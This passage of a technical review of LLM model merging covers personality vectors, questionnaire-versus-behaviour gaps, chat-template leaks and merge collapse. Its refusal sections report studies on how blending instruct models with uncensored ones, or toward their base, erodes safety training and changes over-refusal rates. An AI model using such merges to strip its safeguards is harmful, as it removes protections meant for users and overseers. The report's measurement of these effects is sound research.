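Across all five styles, the measured style changed almost linearly with the merge weight, from half a step beyond one parent to half a step beyond the other. Wang and colleagues also mixed the two datasets in the same proportions and trained a new model on each mixture. In ordinary chat, the merged models followed a straight line more closely than the newly trained models in vocabulary and sentence complexity, but less closely in length, sentiment and politeness. Reply quality, as scored by a separate language model, did not suddenly collapse when they extended the line past either parent.

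They then added the same vectors to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a ready-made assistant with its own way of writing. This is closer to what a hobbyist does. The results varied a lot by style, and the table shows how steeply each style responded to the merge weight compared with the original pair of parents.

| Style | Response in the ready-made assistant |
|---|---|
| Length | 123% |
| Difficulty of vocabulary | 76% |
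| Politeness | 69% |
| Complexity of sentences | 51% |
| Sentiment | 35% |

Length carried over in full, but sentiment only by about a third. On maths problems, the responses for length, vocabulary and complexity were all between 29% and 44%. Wang and colleagues give two likely reasons. A ready-made assistant starts nearer the middle of each scale, so it has less room to change, and a longer maths answer contains different things from a longer chat answer.

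They could also combine two styles, and each measured style still changed roughly evenly with both merge weights. But some settings affected more than one style. Changing the length vector, for instance, also changed sentence complexity. The six combinations shown in the paper have the least overlap of this kind, so they are a favourable sample. A maker who merges a role-play parent for its vivid prose may also get longer replies.

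The main obstacle to using this method on community models is finding the pairs. Someone who downloads a role-play fine-tune usually can't also download a deliberately dull model trained the same way on the same scenes.

### Giving Beethoven a new personality

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a personality vector still works when the receiving model already plays a character. They fine-tuned Llama on a dataset for imitating historical and fictional people, and merged the result with a personality vector, using task arithmetic with DARE:

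θ = θ_base + 0.6τ_character + 1.4τ_trait

Beethoven's Extraversion score rose from 2.4 to 3.9 after the merge. When asked whether he was sometimes shy or inhibited, the original character said he was and recalled an isolated childhood. The merged character replied, "Shy? Me? I am not shy", and added that he was a genius.

Other answers raise the score but sound less like the character. The merged Beethoven calls himself "a social butterfly" and "a true extrovert", which sounds like wording from a personality test. When Sun and colleagues merged Newton with the low-Openness vector and asked whether he had an active imagination, he replied that he did "not have an active imagination". The researchers didn't measure whether the characters kept their knowledge, period or way of speaking. Some loss of character would be unsurprising, since the character vector had a merge weight of only 0.6 and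 the trait vector had 1.4.

The vectors also worked in Korean and Chinese models derived from the same Llama base. The high-Extraversion vector raised the score from 3.15 to 4.44 in the Korean model and from 2.25 to 3.75 in the Chinese one. The low-Extraversion vector lowered the scores by only 0.15 and 0.12. All the training dialogues were in English, so at least the high-Extraversion vector can't consist only of English turns of phrase.

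In a further test, they put the vectors into a model that can read images. Ten people compared how the high-trait and low-trait versions reacted to the same photographs, and judged the high-trait version more favourable towards pictures that people with that trait had liked. This was their only merging experiment in which people directly compared the merged models' writing.

Finally, Sun and colleagues gave the same questionnaire text to the base and to a personality fine-tune, and compared the numbers that each layer passes on. The two models grew less alike from layer to layer, with larger drops in similarity after layer 16. When the base was also given a prompt describing the personality, it stayed close to the fine-tune in every layer, with a similarity above 0.90. On maths problems, the base and fine-tune did not differ significantly. Sun and colleagues infer that the base can already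 represent these personalities and that fine-tuning mainly brings them out. The results fit that reading, but similar numbers don't prove that the prompt and fine-tuning work by the same mechanism.

### Whether questionnaire scores match what a reader notices

Most of this evidence rests on questionnaires, and several recent studies have found that a model's answers about itself are a poor guide to its behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits that language models have, such as refusing too much or adding needless disclaimers. The 25 models gave consistent answers, but when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, the average correlation between the answers and the human ratings was only 0.09. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, and for caution it was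 −0.14. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, came out as slightly less guarded than average on its own answers, but people rated it as one of the more guarded models.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measured personality without raters. They paired real user questions with ready-made replies that expressed different traits, and calculated how likely each of eight open-weight models was to write each reply. The resulting trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.26 with those from the Big Five Inventory, while two versions of the inventory had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. They also found that the wording of questionnaire items reveals which trait is being tested, so a model can recognise the trait and answer to match. Prompts that assigned a demographic persona changed the models' questionnaire answers in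 lifelike ways but not the replies they were likely to write.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap between self-described traits and behaviour in tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) examines whether the method partly explains this gap, since earlier studies relied on broad traits such as the Big Five and usually gave the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions.

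These findings don't transfer directly to Sun and colleagues' merges. Contreras compared different models, whereas Sun and colleagues compared versions of one model and trained the trait into it with dialogues, not questionnaires. Their models also answered in full sentences, so the answers could show some of the models' manner. It is reasonable to accept that their vectors changed the models in the intended direction. But the human check on GPT-4o only confirms that people read the answers the same way GPT-4o does. The experiment didn't test whether a model that says it is outgoing also sounds outgoing when talking about something else.

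*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) used a test much closer to what a role-play user experiences. Two copies of Llama-3-8B with different personalities talked to each other for ten turns, and human readers picked the one that showed more of a given trait, so guessing would be right half the time. The readers also rated how natural the conversation sounded, and Cho and colleagues converted those ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows how well each method's questionnaire scores followed the intended trait.

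| Method | Readers' correct picks | Naturalness | Questionnaire correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with numerical trait scores | 73.3% | 74.4 | 0.93 |
| Activation directions | 78.5% | 20.2 | 0.45 |
| DPG (a generated low-rank weight change) | 69.9% | 66.2 | 0.74 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 | 0.99 |

The activation directions, fixed patterns added to the numbers the model computes as it writes, had the worst questionnaire result in the table, but readers recognised the trait almost as often as with the best method. They also found the conversations very unnatural, which no questionnaire would have revealed. FATE-5's near-perfect questionnaire score should count for less because Cho and colleagues trained it partly on other personality questionnaires.

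None of the four methods merges existing models. DPG is the closest, because it changes the weights in the same low-rank form as a LoRA adapter. Readers could tell its personalities apart a little less often than those produced by a plain prompt, and they found its conversations less natural.

Language models are an imperfect replacement for human readers. Three of them gave the prompted Llama-3-8B conversations 39.4 for naturalness, while people gave them 74.4. The models did agree with people that the activation directions sounded worst by far. Contreras reports that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness to the user correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A maker who tests a merge by having one model interview it and another grade the interview could therefore get a reassuring result that human users would disagree with.

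Open-ended situations are a possible middle way. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, describe a scene, such as children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog, and ask the model what it would do. The question doesn't name a trait, and a program scores the reply. On this test, activation directions beat a detailed personality prompt in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Blas and colleagues also found that changing one trait changed others. Sun and colleagues report single-vector results only for the trait they meant to change, so a merge that scores as more extraverted may also have become less conscientious without anyone noticing.

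### What remains unmeasured in community blends

The parent models in these experiments are much more closely matched than those of a typical role-play merge. Sun and colleagues trained all ten from the same base on the same kind of dialogue, and each differed from its partner in one known trait. The six fine-tunes in Mag Mell come from different makers, who had different aims and in some cases started from merges of their own. The experiments in this section don't show how much of Gutenberg's prose or Chronos-Gold's role-play carried over into Mag Mell.

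Which merging method to use is nearly as open a question. Sun and colleagues compared task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, but didn't test SLERP, Gryphe's layer-by-layer ratios or stacked layers. Their longest samples were 300-word introductions, whereas role-play sessions can run to thousands of words, with narration, several characters and a plot. A merged model could have a strong voice in its first reply and sound like an ordinary assistant by its fiftieth, and a questionnaire given at the start wouldn't detect the change.

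The Big Five also leave out much of what hobbyists mean by tone. Extraversion, for example, doesn't measure how well a narrator writes. The makers' claims are about striking metaphors, stock phrases, the balance of speech and description, and whether a villain stays villainous when the user is polite. Human readers have to judge the metaphors, but some of the other features are easy to count. Anyone could give MythoMist and each of its parents the same few hundred opening scenes, generate several replies to each, and compare how often they use the words MythoMist's maker wanted to remove, such as "ministrations".

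## Testing compliance: what happens to refusals

Refusals are easier to measure than tone, because a program can sort most replies into refusals and answers. When an instruct model is merged with an uncensored one, some merges refuse at a rate between those of their parents, as their makers usually expect. Others follow one parent's habit almost completely, or refuse more or less often than both parents.

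### Two rates and a position between the parents

A useful test reports two numbers:

refusal rate = harmful requests refused ÷ harmful requests asked

compliance rate = harmless requests carried out ÷ harmless requests asked

Refusal rate and compliance rate have to be read together, because a model can get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything, which makes it useless, and a perfect compliance rate by helping with anything. Role-play makers mostly care about the compliance rate, because a villain's threats in a crime story are harmless but can look harmful. Researchers call needlessly refusing to write harmless content like this over-refusal.

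With either rate, a maker can calculate how far a merge has moved from parent A towards parent B:

position = (merge's rate − A's rate) ÷ (B's rate − A's rate)

A position of 0 means the merge refuses as often as A, and 1 means it refuses as often as B. If A refuses 90% of harmful requests, B refuses 10% and the merge refuses 70%, the position is 0.25, so the merge's refusal rate is closer to A's.

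A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a model refuses. With 100 requests, a model that would refuse 80% in the long run can easily refuse anywhere from 72% to 88%. Results can also mislead when a merge is broken and replies with nonsense. The merge will appear compliant if everything except a refusal counts as compliance, and safe if only harmful answers count.

### The first warning and later results

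In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues merged safety-trained models with less safe specialists and used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to judge the replies to a fixed set of prompts. The usual merging methods passed on the specialists' unsafe behaviour along with their expertise. To fix this, the researchers generated examples of safe replies and specialist tasks, then searched for merge weights that did well on both. This method treats safety as another skill to preserve, but developers have to repeat the search for every merge.

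The subtitle suggests that one unsafe parent is enough to undo the safety of the rest. Later work shows that a safe parent can also make a merged model safer. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) merged medical and financial specialists with the general instruct model from the same family. The merged models scored about as well on safety tests as a strongly aligned model and kept the specialists' expertise. Song and Zheng describe another method, SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers to protect a fine-tuned model's safety training.

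*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging techniques did not resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

### Merging an instruct model with an uncensored one

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested the combination that hobbyists use by blending three instruct models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with uncensored versions of the same models. They gave each blend 400 harmful requests as plain prompts and counted a request as answered only if two classifiers both judged the reply unsafe. On a sample of 100 replies, this rule agreed with the researchers' own labels 84% of the time.

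The share of harmful requests answered rose steadily with the uncensored model's merge weight. Across the range, it rose from 20% to 60% for Qwen, from 17% to 53% for Llama and from 48% to 65% for Mistral. Ma and colleagues didn't test an equal blend, but the settings on either side of it suggest that its rate would fall about 0.5 of the way between the two ends for Qwen, 0.3 for Llama and 0.6 for Mistral. The Mistral estimate is the least certain because its two ends are only 17 points apart. "Halfway" is therefore fair only as a first guess for this kind of merge.

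Linear merging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES gave almost the same results, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the task vector, not the method. But their experiment could hardly have shown a difference between methods, because each merge added only one task vector to the instruct model, so the sign election in TIES had no conflicts to resolve. The method could matter much more in a merge with separate role-play and uncensored parents.

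The researchers also merged in a fine-tune for mathematics, which had nothing to do with refusals. At full strength, it cut the share of harmful requests answered to 11% for Qwen and 8% for Llama, but raised it to 65% for Mistral, the same as the uncensored version. They attribute most of the apparent improvement in Qwen and Llama to how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text, and the rise in Mistral to its weaker safety training, which any merge seems to erode. A fine-tune on ordinary instructions also raised Qwen's share from 20% to 28%. A role-play parent could likewise change how often a merge refuses, even if its maker didn't intend it to.

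These figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the uncensored blends also became more willing to carry out harmless ones. The paper's main finding is that results on plain prompts don't predict how a model responds to deliberate attempts to get round its refusals, so a low score on a test like this one doesn't mean a merge is safe to release.

### A refusing parent that took over

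Choudhary and colleagues, whose linear and SLERP merges of two Gemma fine-tunes came up earlier, designed their experiment to see whether a merge can keep two different safety behaviours. They started from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruct model from Google, and fully fine-tuned it in two ways with the same training settings:

- **Classification.** One parent learned from CARES, a collection of medical prompts, to rate how harmful a prompt is on a four-level scale from 0 to 3.
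- **Refusal.** The other learned from WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 examples, to refuse harmful requests, including ones written to trick a model into answering.

They then merged the parents in equal shares using four methods. The table gives the percentages of medical prompts each model rated correctly, harmful WildJailbreak prompts it refused, and harmless prompts it did not refuse.

| Model | Correct ratings | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
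|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Classification parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All the merges are closer to the refusal parent than to the classification parent. On a scale where the classification parent is 0 and the refusal parent is 1, they score between 0.92 and 0.97 on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, the linear merge scores 0.73, TIES scores 0.98 and DARE-TIES scores slightly above 1. The linear merge therefore refuses harmful prompts almost as often as the refusal parent does, but refuses harmless ones somewhat less often.

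The merges lost almost all ability to rate harm. Guessing among four equally common levels would give 25%, so a score of 13% or less suggests that the merges often gave no rating. They may have refused the prompts they were supposed to rate.

The classification parent is a poor stand-in for an uncensored model. It rarely refused, but it had learned to reply with a harm rating instead of doing what the user asked. Its perfect score on harmless prompts means only that it never refused them. The experiment shows that a refusing parent can overwhelm a non-refusing one, but it doesn't show that the same would happen with a parent trained to write whatever the user wants.

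### Why refusal won

Choudhary and colleagues first checked whether the two task vectors pointed in opposite directions, and found that they were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011.

The vectors did differ greatly in length. Across layers, the refusal vector's length ranged from 0.84 to 1.41 and the classification vector's from 0.20 to 0.35, a ratio of roughly four or five to one, so even half of the refusal vector is longer than the whole classification vector. The refusal parent was trained on about 29 times as many examples, which probably explains much of the gap.

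A size difference like this affects TIES and DARE-TIES because, when two parents' changes have opposite signs, these methods keep the larger change. The refusal parent had the larger change in 73.5% of these cases.

The refusal vector's size explains less about the linear and SLERP merges, which were practically identical. Both add half of each task vector to the base, so they contain half of the classification vector however large the refusal vector is. Half may be too little for the model to rate prompts reliably, or the merged model may have been able to rate prompts but refused before doing so. Adding half of the classification vector alone to the unmodified Gemma would separate these explanations. If that model could rate prompts well, the refusal vector would be the cause of the failure.

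The researchers also examined the models' attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention. Gemma-3-1B has 104 of them. For each model, they searched for a small set of heads that preserved its performance when they replaced the output of every other head with an average value. The classification parent needed 76 heads and the refusal parent needed 63, and 46 heads were in both sets.

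The linear merge still needed 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusal parent had used, but only 13 of the 30 that only the classification parent had used, which fits the idea that refusal prevailed over classification. But the DARE-TIES merge refused more harmful prompts than any other merge, even though it still needed only 5 of the 17 refusal heads. Counting the heads a merge still needs from a parent is evidently no substitute for testing its behavior.

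### The same merges with equal training data

To test whether the amount of data was responsible, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal parent on 9,000 examples, the same number used for the classification parent. This reduced the number of large weight changes about fortyfold. They then repeated all four merges.

| Model | Correct ratings | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
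|---|---|---|---|
| Classification parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| New refusal parent | 0.4 | 77.0 | 69.1 |
| Linear merge | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| SLERP merge | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| TIES merge | 0.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

The linear merge's position on harmful prompts moved closer to the middle, from 0.92 to 0.76. TIES still leaned strongly toward refusal. DARE-TIES changed most, going from the most refusing of the four merges to by far the least, and its rating accuracy became the highest.

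Choudhary and colleagues describe this as a reversal, but the classification parent hardly dominated the merge, since 20% accuracy is still below guessing. The other two figures, 29.2% and 92.4%, are almost the same as the unmodified Gemma's 28.7% and 92.9%. DARE-TIES may therefore have removed so much of both parents that the merge behaves like the base model again, apart from some remaining ability to rate prompts. It would take several merges with different random seeds to show how typical this result is.

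The researchers treat the rerun as support for their view that the size of the weight changes decides which parent's behaviour the merged model keeps, but they acknowledge an important weakness. The new refusal parent had smaller weight changes, but it also refused less often, at 77% instead of 88%. Either difference could have made its behaviour easier to lose. They suggest scaling the original parents' task vectors to the same length before merging, which would change the size without retraining.

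They also caution that they studied only one small model, one pair of parents and equal merge weights, and didn't test general knowledge, reasoning or ordinary instruction following. Some unequal mixture might have kept both behaviours.

### How quickly safety training fades

An instruct model is a fine-tune of a pre-trained model, so makers can also blend it back towards its base. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this in steps of 10% for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They mainly wanted to make instruct models less overconfident, but they also ran two safety tests. A higher score is safer on ToxiGen, which concerns hateful statements, while a lower score is safer on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The table also includes Gemma's results on IFEval, the test of instruction following.

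| Instruct model's share | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, IFEval | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (instruct) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

ToxiGen scores fall most in the first step away from the instruct model. When the merge was still 90% instruct model, Gemma had lost 65% of its advantage over the base model and Qwen had lost all of it. Gemma's ability to follow instructions barely changed in that step, so someone who tested only that ability would have missed the drop.

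It is less clear what changed. Neither test counts refusals. Hu and colleagues call ToxiGen a test of toxic generation, but in the standard version in their evaluation software, the model judges whether a given statement is hateful. If they used that version, the merges lost the ability to recognise hateful statements, which doesn't mean they became more likely to write them. Gemma's scores also stay between 43.2 and 43.3 from the base model up to an equal blend, as they would if the model gave the same answer to every question.

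WMDP scores barely changed, which makes sense because the benchmark tests knowledge. Instruction training teaches a model when to withhold an answer much more than it removes knowledge from pre-training, and multiple-choice questions give the model little reason to refuse.

Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is "inherently at least as safe" as the base model, which anyone can already download, but their own results don't fully support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and every Gemma merge scored slightly worse than the base on WMDP. The differences are small, but a blend of two models can be worse than both, so the base's score isn't a guaranteed minimum.

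### Merging helpful, honest and harmless models

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring both rates across many merging methods. The researchers made five versions each of two instruct models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, by training them further on pairs of replies in which one was marked as better. Three versions learned from examples chosen for a single aim (helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness), and two from examples that combined helpfulness with one of the other aims. The researchers then merged each model's five versions.

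They used Salad-Bench to test replies to harmful requests and OR-Bench to test over-refusal. Higher scores are better on both. The table covers the methods described in this report and DELLA-TIES, a method related to DARE-TIES in which the chance of dropping a change depends on the size of the change.

| Model | Llama, Salad-Bench | Llama, OR-Bench | Mistral, Salad-Bench | Mistral, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
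| Instruct model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Range of the five parents | 89.8–92.4 | 22.0–58.9 | 74.8–85.4 | 60.8–86.1 |
| Mean of the parents' scores | 91.1 | 38.1 | 80.6 | 74.9 |
| Plain average of the weights | 91.7 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 91.4 | 28.3 | 83.9 | 71.0 |
| TIES | 89.1 | 29.1 | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| DARE | 91.9 | 38.8 | 83.8 | 71.0 |
| DARE-TIES | 92.2 | 36.9 | 82.3 | 81.9 |
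| DELLA-TIES | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 84.3 |

Averaging the weights came close to averaging the behaviour, with the plain average scoring within 3.4 points of the parents' mean in all four columns. This is the compromise hobbyists hope for, and it contrasts sharply with the Gemma experiment. One difference is that all five parents came from an instruct model that already handled most harmful requests safely, and further training changed Llama's Salad-Bench score by less than 1.5 points. That can't be the whole explanation, because the parents' OR-Bench scores differed widely and the plain average still landed near their mean. These parents' task vectors may also have been closer in size than those of the Gemma parents.

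The other methods were less predictable, and a maker can't expect a method's effect on refusals in one model to hold for another. On Llama, DELLA-TIES scored 70.0 for over-refusal, compared with 58.9 for the best parent, but it scored below every parent on harmful requests. On Mistral, it stayed within the parents' range. On OR-Bench, TIES did much worse than the plain average with Llama and much better with Mistral.

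These results also show why the two rates should stay separate. Yang and colleagues average Salad-Bench and OR-Bench into a single harmlessness score, on which DELLA-TIES on Llama improved by 33.7% over the instruct model. All of that improvement came from fewer needless refusals, and the merge was 3.2 points worse on harmful requests.

### The effect of context

Most of these tests send a request on its own, while a role-play session normally begins with a character description and continues for many turns. In *Smart and still fun*, a Hugging Face discussion of the community merge WinterGoliath, the user coffeedean reported no "alignment issues", presumably meaning unwanted refusals, but thought the model might be "slightly more aligned with an empty or light context".

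This is one person's tentative impression, without a count or a comparison with the parent models. If it is right, testing with single requests would overstate how often the merge refuses in ordinary use. Two parents with the same refusal score on bare requests could also behave differently in the middle of a story. Makers can check by running the same harmless requests with and without a typical character description.

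### What decides which parent wins

The most useful clue before a merge is the size of the weight changes, which a maker can check by comparing the lengths of the parents' task vectors, matrix by matrix. A ratio of four or five to one is a reason to expect a lopsided result, particularly with TIES. The evidence for this is thin, and size hardly mattered in Rahamim and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their adapters each taught a single fact and differed less in size than the two Gemma parents did.

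Low overlap between task vectors does little to prevent one behaviour from displacing another. The Gemma vectors were almost at right angles, and one behaviour still displaced the other. Both parents had learned how to respond to harmful-looking prompts, but one refused them and the other rated them, and a model can't do both. By the same reasoning, though nobody has tested this, a role-play parent and an instruct parent should compete most over dark fiction, which one writes and the other may decline, and hardly at all over a conversation in a tavern.

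The merging method affects refusals once there are two or more task vectors, but no method reliably raises or lowers them. Among the Gemma merges, the DARE-TIES one refused most often in one run and least often in the other. The starting model also matters, as the maths merges showed, so a recipe that leaves Llama's refusals intact may weaken Mistral's.

None of these studies tested a community role-play merge. They don't cover layer-stacked models like Goliath, layer-by-layer ratios like those in MythoMax, or recipes with as many ancestors as Mag Mell. They also score each reply as a refusal or an answer, which misses much of what role-play users complain about. A model can avoid a scene without refusing it, for example by letting the villain repent, cutting away before the fight or adding a moral at the end.

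A maker could give a merge and each of its parents the same few hundred harmless requests, half of them for dark fiction and half for everyday scenes. Readers who didn't know which model wrote each reply would mark the request as carried out, softened or refused. The maker would measure the refusal rate separately, using a standard set of harmful requests. Makers who call a merge "uncensored" could then say how it compares with its parents on both tests.

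## Testing coherence: how merges break and how to compare them with their parents

A merge can have the right tone and refusal rate but still be unusable because it writes the user's lines, ignores its instructions or produces gibberish. Stacked models tend to break at their joins. Merges that average weights or add task vectors have other weak points, and a maker can check each of these weak points separately.

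### Mismatched chat formats

An instruct model learns to read conversations in a fixed layout called its chat template. Control tokens, which users normally don't see, mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When the model writes the end-of-turn token, the chat program stops generation and waits for the user.

Parents may use different chat templates, such as ChatML, Llama 3's or Zephyr's, and therefore different end-of-turn tokens. Suppose two parents each end a reply with their own token 80% of the time. An equal merge might give each token a probability of about 40%. If the chat program stops at only one of these tokens, the merge will often continue past the end of its reply and write the user's next message.

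In *Feedback / ChatML format issues*, SerialKicked described a likely case of a merge mixing its parents' chat templates. When used with ChatML, the model occasionally added the user and system markers of another template, apparently Zephyr's, followed by text that suited those roles. The model's owner replied that not all the parents had learned ChatML, and called the model "a mildly unstable merge" that was more creative in return.

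The wrong tokenizer can cause similar leaks. In *Token leak*, Varkoyote reported that a merge's first reply ended with the word "user" and later attempts with "assistant" or a name. Its maker, redrix, blamed the recipe for taking the tokenizer from Mag Mell instead of combining those of all the parents, and promised to redo the merge.

Mergekit's combined tokenizer, `union`, keeps every parent's tokens, according to Arcee's documentation. If a parent lacks a token, mergekit fills in the base model's embedding (the numbers that represent the token), the embedding from the only model that has it, or an average. The merge method then blends these embeddings, so a control token can remain in the vocabulary but work less well than before. A recipe can avoid this by forcing one parent's embeddings for chosen tokens. Setting `chat_template` to `auto` selects the most common template among the parents,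 but it doesn't remove the other formats from the weights.

If the tokenizer has no single token for an end marker, the model has to write it as several tokens. A user in the discussion *tokenize ChatML format* found that one model's tokenizer split ChatML's end marker into seven ordinary tokens, and that the model sometimes wrote the marker incorrectly. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time gets all seven right only 93% of the time. A participant in *Model follows ChatML format, but does not have the special tokens* pointed out that telling the program to stop at any one of the pieces doesn't solve the problem, because the same characters are common in program code.

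A leaked marker may have a cause other than merging. On Hugging Face, ProjectXMP reported an end marker after every reply from a role-play model trained on ChatML. The model's makers had never seen this, but they had tested it through a different interface. The cause of Mag Mell's leaks is also unclear. In *MN-12B-Mag-Mell-R1*, inflatebot writes that early test versions tended to leak tokens and that the released version should mostly be free of this. A note from December 2024 adds that cache quantization, which stores the model's working memory of a conversation less precisely, may cause the leaks or make them worse.

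To check for these faults, a maker can display control tokens and collect a few hundred replies from the merge and from each parent. The maker can then count the replies that contain a stray marker or role name and those that reach the length limit without stopping. If the parents show few of these faults in the same software, the merge or its tokenizer is the likely cause. Custom stop strings, which redrix suggested as a temporary fix, should be off during this test because they hide the fault.

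Researchers have also tried to protect the format during the merge. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) adds an instruct model's task vector to a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking in a set format before it answers. The method first removes the part of the task vector that would disrupt that format.

### Sampler settings that hide damage

Inflatebot tested Mag Mell at a temperature of 1.25 and a Min-P of 0.2. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. Min-P then discards every token less than a fifth as likely as the top candidate. If the top candidate has a probability of 50%, it discards those below 10%. If the output is incoherent, inflatebot recommends raising Min-P or lowering the temperature.

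This is sensible advice for users, but such a strict filter can also hide damage. A merge that has started to give nonsense words a 5% chance would still look coherent with the filter on. To see what merging changed, a maker should also compare the merge with its parents at a temperature of 1 with the filter off.

Inflatebot found these settings "fairly stable up to 10K", presumably 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 English words. The note omits how many conversations this covers and what went wrong in longer ones. It has no figure for the parents, so the limit could come from Mistral Nemo or the sampler rather than from merging.

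### Changes that add up to too much

Sun and colleagues checked their personality merges with AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction following. A single personality vector made no notable difference to scores at any merge weight up to 2.0. With five vectors, each weighted from 0.1 to 0.5, scores fell once the weights added up to more than 2. The evidence for this limit comes from the top of the range, where the total was 2.5.

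The size of the change probably doesn't explain the drop by itself. If the five vectors are equally long and each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding them at 0.5 each moves the model by

√(0.5² × (5 + 20 × 0.3)) ≈ 1.66

times the length of one vector. A single vector at 2.0 moves it further and did no harm. Sun and colleagues report similarities above 0.3, but the average would have to reach 0.55 before the two distances matched.

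A total of 2 is not safe for other parents either. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one specialised in maths and the other in code. They shortened the longer task vector to match the other, then gave both the same merge weight. The table shows average scores on six tests.

| Sum of the two merge weights | Task arithmetic | TIES |
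|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 61.1 |
| 1.0 | 28.8 | 30.4 |

When the merge weights added up to 1, as in an ordinary average, the task arithmetic merge did roughly as well as guessing. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 8.6 to about 460,000.

These parents had moved much further from their base than a typical fine-tune. To see how training affects a merge, Lee and colleagues trained their own Japanese specialist and biomedical specialist. After a billion tokens of training each, merging them did no harm. The researchers then trained them on up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Both specialists improved in their own fields, but their merge scored 20.3 points below the base.

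Lee and colleagues also propose a warning score that a maker can compute from the weights in minutes, before merging:

score = c × √(I / K)

K is the number of parents, c is the number by which the maker multiplies the average task vector, and I is the variance between the parents' changes to each weight, averaged over the weights. In a set of 22 merges, five of the seven that collapsed scored above 0.0019, and none of the other 15 did. The researchers also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges in advance and got 12 right, compared with the nine they would have got right by predicting "harmless" every time.

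One of the missed failures was a merge of Qwen's code model with the instruct version of the same model. The score measures disagreement between the parents, and these two had moved far from the base in nearly the same direction. A low score therefore can't rule out a collapse.

A merge of the maths model with a role-play model called EVA scored only 0.000019 and matched the base on the six tests combined, which is reassuring for role-play merges. But shortening the longer task vector probably reduced the maths model's contribution to almost nothing, so a hobbyist who merges the same two models without this step could get a much worse result.

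For merges above the threshold, Lee and colleagues offer a repair called PRISM, which averages the task vectors, sets small changes to zero and shrinks the rest. It raised the maths and code merge's score from 49.5 to 67.8. However, the resulting task vector was only 2.2% as long as the plain average, and scaling the plain average down to that length gave 68.1. PRISM did better on coding tests, but a merge this close to its base is unlikely to have much of either parent's voice.

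A merged model can also lose particular skills while the rest still work. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged eight fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained for a different language task. The plain average lost 1.6% of the specialist's accuracy at judging sentiment but 75% at working out what a pronoun refers to. The DARE merge scored zero on two two-choice tests. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form.

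Cao and colleagues found that the choice of tasks affected the losses far more than the merging method did. Differences in the models' activations predicted the damage, but conflicts between the weight changes hardly did. Lee and colleagues likewise found that sign conflicts, which TIES tries to resolve, poorly predicted collapse.

The practical check is to build the merge at several strengths and give each version the same instructions, such as "answer in exactly three sentences" or "never mention the war". If the failures disappear at a lower strength, the original merge weights were too high.

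### Signals that shrink inside the model

Averaging can also weaken the signals that pass from layer to layer. Suppose the same unit in two parents produces signals a and b, each with variance σ², a measure of how much the signal changes from one input to the next. If r is the correlation between them, their average has variance

σ² × (1 + r) / 2

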